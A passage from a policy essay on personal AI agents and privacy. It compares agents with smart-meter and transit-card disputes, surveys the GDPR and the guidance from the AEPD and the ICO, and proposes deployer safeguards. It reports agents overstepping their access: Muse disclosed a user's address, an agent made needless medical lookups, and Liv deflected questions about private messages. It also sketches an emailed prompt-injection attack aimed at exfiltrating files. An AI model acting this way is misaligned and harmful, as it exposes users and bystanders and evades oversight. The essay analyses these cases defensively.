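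Older systems also hold data about bystanders. A smart meter records the electricity a guest uses, and a family doctor's file may mention a patient's parents. An agent goes further because it reads what bystanders wrote and may save it or repeat it to somebody else. *AI SNITCHES*, a campaign page from the American digital rights group Fight for the Future, describes an agent that books a holiday rental for friends. The agent needs their messages to work out what everyone wants and when they are free. When it launched the campaign in March, Fight for the Future (2026) argued that such an agent compromises anyone who contacts its user.

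Bystanders may agree to an agent's presence without understanding what it does. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes Liv, a personal agent whose user brought it into a group chat. Members thought of it as something like ChatGPT, which most people use alone. But Liv also remembered private conversations with its user, and what the group wrote could end up in its memory or in a later chat with different people. Liv deflected when private messages came up. This account of one agent can't show how common such misunderstandings are.

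Encryption does not stop agents from reading messages, as Muse's access to Signal messages showed. EFF wants the AI built into devices to stay out of encrypted conversations unless the user opts in. That would prevent much accidental exposure, but a user who opts in also exposes what everyone else in the conversation wrote.

### Choice, rivals and dependence

In the earlier disputes, a right to refuse often calmed people who objected to compulsion. Users of personal agents mostly have that right already, because they can delete the agent or try a rival, as Matt Robb did after Muse gave his address to a buyer. If the same pattern holds, unhappy users will leave or ask for a fix, and few will campaign to have agents stopped. Leaving helps less if the rivals have the same fault, and the audit suggests that many do.

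Staff whose employer made them let an agent read their work email would be in much the same position as a household facing a compulsory meter. So would citizens if a government office dealt only with agents. Compulsion united objectors to the earlier rollouts around a simple demand, but it did not reliably stop those rollouts. Judging by the Dutch case, staff would win a right to refuse, and the employer would keep the agent for everyone who did not refuse.

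Software is also much easier to change than equipment. A technician has to visit each home to replace a meter, whereas Meta removed its Instagram tagging feature three days after launch. AI companies will therefore probably make concessions faster than the Dutch travel companies did. Those concessions will also be easier to reverse, since a company can bring a feature back with another update.

Growing dependence, however, makes a complete withdrawal less likely the longer people use agents, even if they come to dislike how the agents handle data. The three rollouts that stopped did so before anyone relied on them. After two years, an agent may have stored its user's preferences, be connected to all her accounts and be halfway through several tasks.

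The same applies to the standards behind them. Of the 22 companies in the audit, 16 already use MCP in their own products, while only five use A2A. A privacy field should be easier to add now than after thousands of developers have built without one, according to Collingridge's argument about timing. Developers know about the issue. In January, OpenAI (2026) reported on a privacy workshop that included a session on agents and privacy preferences.

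### Who could stop an agent?

A company can launch a personal agent without approval from a body like the Dutch Senate, and no single authority oversees everything the agent does. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that in the EU, national market regulators and the European Commission's AI Office share enforcement of the AI Act. The Act also divides duties between the company that makes the model, the one that builds the agent and the organisation that uses it. If the patient's diagnosis reached her manager, each could blame another. Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, a category that excludes many agents, and lawmakers have postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

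Italy's order against ChatGPT showed that data protection regulators still have power, but that power may shrink. Soares (2026) reports in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* that EU member states support changes that would remove the unconditional right to object and explicitly accept legitimate interest as a basis for training AI.

Private companies may matter as much. Apple can restrict what any agent on a Mac can read, and a clinic can refuse to deal with agents at all. Because no single body can block agents everywhere, halts will probably be partial. An agent might lose a feature, a country or access to one kind of device but continue elsewhere.

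### What would set off a dispute?

Many of the earlier disputes started or got worse after a revelation. Agents will probably produce plenty of revelations too, but people notice some failures much more easily than others. Robb found out what Muse had done because a buyer came to his home, whereas nobody would have noticed the needless lookups in the medical experiment without the tool logs. The public will therefore probably be much angrier about the messages agents send and the actions they take than about what they read.

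Such anger may not be mainly about privacy. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (Nayan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,514 posts about these concerns from medical communities on Reddit. Of these, 31.6 per cent were about human oversight, about 29 per cent were about safety, and no more than 0.5 per cent were about sharing data with third parties. The last figure understates concern about data, because posts about model training (13.1 per cent) and about collecting and keeping data were counted separately. Although the posts were about medical AI in general, not agents specifically, they suggest that an agent that cancelled the wrong operation would cause more outrage than one that read too many emails.

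### What could a company give up?

Operators in the earlier disputes usually gave up a use of data that the service could run without, as Octopus did with its data sales. Advertising and human review look just as easy to drop, because an agent can move an appointment without either. If the pattern holds, companies will give them up under pressure, unless advertising pays for the agent. ChatGPT already carries advertisements, although OpenAI says that advertisers do not receive users' conversations or memories.

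Bystanders' demands are harder to meet. An agent can't manage an inbox without reading other people's messages, just as the Dutch railway couldn't charge by distance without recording journeys. Passengers who objected to the recording lost in court. Judging by that case, bystanders may win limits on what agents store or pass on, but not a general right to keep agents out of their conversations.

They may have more political support than those passengers did. In *Tech Companies Are Trying to Shift the Entire Concept of Privacy (Again)*, Klosowski (2026) argues that devices such as recording glasses make one person's privacy choices affect strangers, colleagues and family. According to Soares, five countries, including France and Germany, have asked for a common EU position on smart glasses, partly because bystanders lack protection. Unlike a pair of glasses, an agent in somebody else's inbox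 is invisible to the people it affects.

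## What should those who deploy AI agents do differently?

Before launching an agent, deployers should show why it needs each kind of data. They should start it with little access and let people refuse it without losing the underlying service. When someone withdraws access, the deployer should also delete any copies of their data. Someone outside the organization should be able to pause a harmful data flow, and the deployer should publish the conditions it must meet before using data for a new purpose. European law already requires some of this. Each measure adds expense or inconvenience, and the case for them is strongest where people have to use the agent.

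### What the law already requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, requires organisations to build data protection into a system's design and default settings. They must also assess the impact beforehand if the processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk. People can object to processing that an organisation justifies by legitimate interest or a public task, and the organisation must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. This right doesn't cover processing based on a contract or consent, but people can withdraw their consent.

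Regulators have only begun to explain what these duties mean for agents. The most detailed guide so far is *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), from the Spanish data protection authority, AEPD. The guide describes agents as a new technology but does not treat an impact assessment as compulsory in every case, because the need for one depends on the task. An agent that looks up opening hours may not need one, while an agent that reads patients' letters almost certainly does.

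The guide covers organisations and leaves out agents that people use at home. The GDPR exempts purely household activities, so a user who lets her agent read her sister's messages is probably not breaking it, but the company that supplies the agent is not exempt.

In Britain, the ICO holds organisations responsible for what their agents do with personal data. In its January report, it warns against agents that have no clear purpose, connect to databases they don't need, or cannot be stopped. But *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*, from Inside Privacy, points out that the report is expressly not guidance. In May the ICO (2026) promised dedicated guidance on agents and a code of practice on AI during 2026/27.

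The GDPR may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it and other digital laws, in a package pitched as saving businesses 5 billion euros by 2029 (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the current definition of personal data and clarify the rules on pseudonymised data (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). They also want to simplify AI training, which Rudl sees as weakening data protection (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

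None of this is law yet. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* explains that the Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, and noyb's *Ranking* covers more than 1,000 amendments that members of Parliament have proposed on privacy alone. A company that designs an agent for the looser rules is therefore relying on rules that could still change.

Changes to the AI Act have postponed its duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The European Parliament approved the changes in June, and its *AI Act* (2026) presents them as help for companies that have to comply. Until those duties apply, the GDPR remains the main check on agents that handle personal data in the EU.

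### Show why each flow is needed

Before launch, a deployer can list which data the agent reads, where it sends them and why, then test whether the agent could work without each data flow. The AEPD notes that using an agent is not a purpose in itself, and it also applies the test to individual steps. For example, an agent answering an email needs the recipient's name to send the reply but not to check its grammar, and it has no reason to analyse the text when sending it.

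Suppose a company tests its agent twice on the same 500 appointment requests. The agent gets 480 right when it can search the whole inbox and 475 right when it can see only messages from clinics. The company would then have to justify giving the agent access to everybody's private mail for an improvement of one percentage point.

Cuijpers and Koops found that in the first Dutch bills on smart meters, the government had combined energy advice, network monitoring, fraud detection and remote control in one device, which confused the argument about why any of them was necessary. The same problem can arise with a personal agent if its maker justifies access to an inbox as a way to help the user, but also uses the messages to improve its products.

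Testing takes time, and it can't cover everything an agent might need to read for the user. An agent is useful partly because it finds things nobody thought to look for, such as an email saying that the clinic has moved. But the company's own uses of the data, such as logging, analytics and training, don't vary with the task, so the company can justify each one separately.

### Start with little access

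The AEPD recommends a minimum standard that security engineers developed for web browsers and later adapted to agents. Without human supervision, an agent should have at most two of these abilities:

- reading material that strangers can send it
- reaching sensitive data
- acting on its own

If an agent automatically answers email from anybody and can search the whole mailbox, a stranger could email it instructions to send out private files. The deployer can require a person to approve each reply, keep the agent away from sensitive data, or let it read only material from sources the deployer has verified.

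Processing data on the user's device further reduces what the company can access. In the earlier example of the hospital appointment, a small model on the patient's phone could find the clinic's letter and send only the date and department to a larger model on the company's servers. Her sister's message about a scan would stay on the phone.

Local processing is not automatically safe, as the first version of Microsoft's Recall showed. The small models that run on phones also make more mistakes, and older phones may not run them well. If the model misses an email saying a clinic has moved, the patient goes to the wrong building. Companies can fairly say that many users would accept less privacy for fewer errors. They should let those users widen the agent's access, but broad access should not be the default.

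### Let people refuse and keep the service

People who refuse an agent or a disputed use of their data should keep any service that can be provided without it. A patient who doesn't want to deal with a clinic's booking agent should still be able to phone. Someone who refuses to let her data train AI should keep her search history, as Google accepted in November. Dutch households could likewise refuse detailed meter readings at no cost.

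Keeping staff as an alternative to an AI agent costs money. Suppose a city council handles 100,000 enquiries a year, and each costs 6 euros when staff answer it and 1 euro when an agent does.

| | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Staff answer everything | €600,000 |
| Agent answers everything | €100,000 |
| 10% of residents refuse the agent | €150,000 |

If residents refused at the same rate as Dutch consumers refused smart meters, the council would give up 50,000 euros of a 500,000-euro saving. The cost could be higher, because an office can't always shrink in proportion to the number of callers.

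Other residents would pay for that choice, and they may reasonably ask why. The justification is stronger for a council than for a private company, because residents can't take their housing claim to a competitor. A right to refuse also can't cover data that a service requires, such as the emails an inbox agent has to read.

The deployer should check that refusal works, using the same conditions as for any other opt-out. Bystanders need a separate way to refuse because they have no account with the agent's maker. OpenAI's objection form for people who didn't use ChatGPT is a precedent, but a form helps only those who know an agent is reading their messages.

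### Make withdrawal reach the copies

When a user disconnects her email, the company should also delete what the agent has already taken from it. That requires tracing. Each time the agent saves a note or passes something on, the software records which message it came from and who received it. For the hospital appointment, the result might look like this:

| Copy | After the patient disconnects her email |
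|---|---|
| The agent's note that she attends a heart clinic | The company deletes it |
| Text in the model provider's log | The provider deletes it by a published date |
| The clinic's record of the new appointment | The clinic keeps it |
| The message to her manager | The agent can't take it back |

The GDPR already requires an organisation that erases personal data to tell those it shared the data with, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The AEPD wants people to be able to change or withdraw consent even when several organisations hold the data. It also distinguishes switching off an agent's memory from merely telling the agent to ignore what it has stored.

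The complaints about Instinct show why a deployer should test whether deletion works. The deployer can email a test account an invented fact, such as an allergy to kiwi fruit, let the agent read the email, and then disconnect the account. It can then search the agent's memory and logs for "kiwi", since asking the agent whether it remembers proves little.

Tracing can itself threaten privacy, because a record of every message an agent has used is a detailed account of somebody's life. The AEPD warns that such logs can turn into surveillance. It suggests that components used for many purposes, such as the language model, should log the origin and type of each request but not its content. The organisation responsible for each purpose would keep the detailed record and set a date for deleting it.

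Complete withdrawal is sometimes impossible. A company can't easily remove one person's emails from a trained model, which is a good reason to ask before training on them. Before a user connects her account, the company should list any data it may be unable to remove later.

### Give an outsider the power to pause

Deployers can automate some protection. The AEPD describes "circuit breakers", which stop an agent when it does something abnormal, such as opening a huge number of records. But a circuit breaker can't determine whether a normal, planned use of data is acceptable. A deployer could have an independent reviewer assess that, and give the reviewer access to its logs and a contractual right to suspend a particular data flow.

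The older cases suggest that reviewers are more effective when they can block a proposal or system than when they can only comment on it. The Dutch Senate got a new bill because it could reject the old one. Italy's temporary order against ChatGPT led to changes within a month. By contrast, England's National Data Guardian could only advise on the NHS data platform, and she had relied on an assessment that was wrong about who could see patients' records. Reviewers therefore need to see the access records themselves as well as the deployer's description of them.

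A pause can also cause harm. If the pause comes after an agent has cancelled a patient's old appointment but before it has booked a new one, the patient has no appointment. The software should finish or undo the task before pausing, unless doing so would cause the harm that the reviewer wants to prevent.

It is hard to find a suitable reviewer. One paid by the company may be lenient to win the next contract, while an official who is blamed for leaks but never for delays may be too cautious. Publishing the reviewer's decisions would help with the first problem, and a time limit on pauses would help with the second. For instance, a pause could end after 30 days unless the reviewer gave written reasons to extend it. Data protection authorities can already ban processing under the GDPR, but they usually step in after a system has launched.

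### Publish the conditions for new purposes

An agent's tasks are open-ended, so the ICO worries that companies will define its purpose too broadly. A purpose like "helping the user" could justify almost any use of her data. A company can avoid this by leaving the user's tasks open-ended but publishing a complete list of its own uses of her data. To add a use, it would have to name the data and recipients, explain why existing data isn't enough, notify users, and ask for consent if they wouldn't expect the change. The GDPR already requires organisations to inform people before using their data for a new purpose.

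Publishing such a list is not enough. Dutch grid operators publish their approved uses of meter data, and Cuijpers and Koops note that the amended law also required energy companies to report each year on how they had met the data rules. The number of uses still grew under the law's exception for technical management.

A published procedure can make function creep look respectable, because the company writes the conditions, decides that it has met them, and adds the new purpose. To make this harder, each new purpose could expire after a year unless the company showed that it had worked. The conditions could also be part of the contract with users, so that the company couldn't quietly rewrite them. With these changes, product teams would have to wait longer and might abandon some useful features.

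### When a public body makes people use an agent

Suppose the same council wants an agent to read the mailboxes of its 1,000 employees, file their messages and draft replies to residents. The table applies the four Article 8 questions from the dispute over Dutch meters.

| Question | If staff may decline | If staff must use it |
|---|---|---|
| Does it interfere with private life or correspondence? | Less for staff who freely agree, but still for people who write to them | Yes, for both groups |
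| Does the law provide for it? | The council needs a legal basis for processing the messages | It also needs a basis for compelling staff |
| Does it serve a recognised interest? | Probably, the country's economic well-being | The same |
| Is it necessary in a democratic society? | The council must justify what the agent reads | It must also show why a right to decline would defeat the purpose |

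The answer to the first question is fairly clear, because the European Court of Human Rights held in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) that Article 8 protects messages people send at work. On the second question, the council should not rely on a general power to organise its offices, because a Dutch court found general supervisory powers too vague a basis for obtaining students' travel records.

Most of the dispute would be about necessity, where the council could count only the time that compulsion saves beyond voluntary use. Suppose the agent saves each of the council's 1,000 employees 20 minutes a day, or about 333 hours in total. If 800 employees would use it voluntarily, the council gets about 267 of those hours without forcing anyone. It would have to justify overriding the other 200 employees by the remaining 67 hours alone. An agent that worked only in a shared mailbox for enquiries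 might save much of the same time without opening anyone's personal messages.

The council would have a better argument if the agent were of little use unless everybody took part, perhaps because residents' files would otherwise be incomplete. Two lawyers, Rainer Knyrim and Gerald Trieb, made a similar argument that smart meters would pay for themselves only if the vast majority of homes had one. Cuijpers and Koops wanted a careful study of the figures first, and doubted that economic benefits would necessarily outweigh privacy even then. They thought it safer to start with a voluntary rollout and monitor its costs and benefits.

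On these assumptions, compulsory access to whole mailboxes would probably fail the strict version of the test, while a compulsory agent in the shared mailbox might pass. A court that asked only whether the measure was reasonable could allow more. For residents, the result depends on whether they can reach the council another way. If the agent is the only way to claim a benefit, the council has to explain why it can't keep a telephone line.

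Employees should also be able to decline the agent without their manager knowing, since they may otherwise accept it for fear that refusing will look bad. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) describes a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded that the proposed GDPR changes would weaken employees' data rights. If so, staff may find it harder to learn what the agent has collected about them.

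Article 8 binds states, so for a private company the four questions are only a guide. But Article 8 can still matter in disputes with private companies. Bărbulescu worked for a private firm, and he won his case against Romania because its courts had not protected him adequately.

### Does it help to involve users in the design?

Public participation is a popular answer to disputes like these, but it can lead people to trust a system because they helped to make it. Fell (2026) studied this in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, using agents meant to represent people's views on household energy. He recruited 12 people in the UK through an online panel, choosing them for variety in age, gender, home technology and experience with AI.

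The participants first answered a survey about their values, personality and home, and a language model turned each person's answers into a short description of them. In an online interview scheduled for an hour, the participants corrected the description, compared their agent's answers with their own, and refined the description where the answers differed. The participants and their agents then answered questions about five new situations, and the participants did not see their agents' answers.

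Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. Results on the new questions were more mixed. The agents' answers resembled one another much more than people's did, and the agents never chose a neutral answer, though people sometimes did.

One question was about slowing electric car charging when renewable power was scarce. Whenever a person and an agent took opposite sides, the person opposed the idea and the agent supported it. The people worried about needing their car urgently, while the agents focused on the benefits to the grid. Nobody could have noticed this pattern by looking at only one agent.

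Fell thinks co-design may act as an "overtrust engine". People see their own details in the agent's answers, want something they helped build to succeed, and have mostly tested the agent on cases where they could fix its mistakes. Some changed their minds because they preferred the agent's answer. That may be reasonable, since few people have firm views on energy tariffs and a good argument can improve those views.

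The study is too small to show how common overtrust is, as Fell acknowledges, and it used only one model. It had no comparison group that received an agent without helping to design it, so it can't show that participation caused the trust. It also tested personal agents, not public consultations about whether to introduce an agent.

Deployers still have a reason not to treat participants' satisfaction as proof that an agent is safe. They should test the agent on cases the participants haven't seen and compare results across many users. Participation is more useful for finding objections. In the study, people who opposed a special energy tariff for poorer households could point out that their agents had wrongly assumed they would support it. In a consultation on a council's inbox agent, staff and residents should likewise be able to reject the plan, not only adjust the agent's settings.

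### What caution would cost

Deployers have a strong case against constantly asking for permission. If an agent asks before opening each of 100 messages a day, and each request takes the user five seconds, she spends over eight minutes a day on approvals. She will soon approve requests without reading them. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research on voice assistants in which people wanted control but disliked frequent interruptions. In their own study, participants often gave an assistant too much permission or too little, so more questions don't guarantee better decisions.

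This supports asking users fewer questions, but it doesn't justify giving agents wide access. If an agent can read only what it needs, the user has less to approve. The AEPD would reserve human approval for actions such as deleting data permanently, sending messages or making payments, and would let users set limits, such as a maximum price. An agent could then check ten possible appointments without asking, and ask for approval only once, before it cancels the existing one.

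Delay is a more serious problem, as German households found while they waited for smart meters. If an agent would save a million people ten minutes a day, they would lose 15 million hours in total from a 90-day delay. People too ill to deal with their own paperwork may lose the most.

Such estimates need the same scrutiny as the privacy claims. Dutch smart meters saved only about a third as much electricity as officially forecast. If the agent's benefits fell short by the same proportion, the delay would mean about 5 million lost hours. The calculation also applies only if the whole product has to wait. A company could often launch the appointment feature on time and postpone only the training on users' messages.

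Refusing to use agents at all could sacrifice some privacy. The AEPD warns that irrational rejection can be as harmful as uncritical acceptance, and notes that an agent can process sensitive data without exposing them to staff. For example, an agent might confirm that a medical letter supports a benefit claim, so no clerk has to read the diagnosis. That advantage disappears if the agent's supplier keeps the letter for its own purposes.

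The burden should therefore depend on what is at stake. A months-long outside review makes little sense for an assistant that reads one calendar and that its user can delete in a minute. Narrow access and working deletion would provide most of the protection that user needs. A council that wants to give an agent access to every employee's mailbox should wait until such a review is finished.
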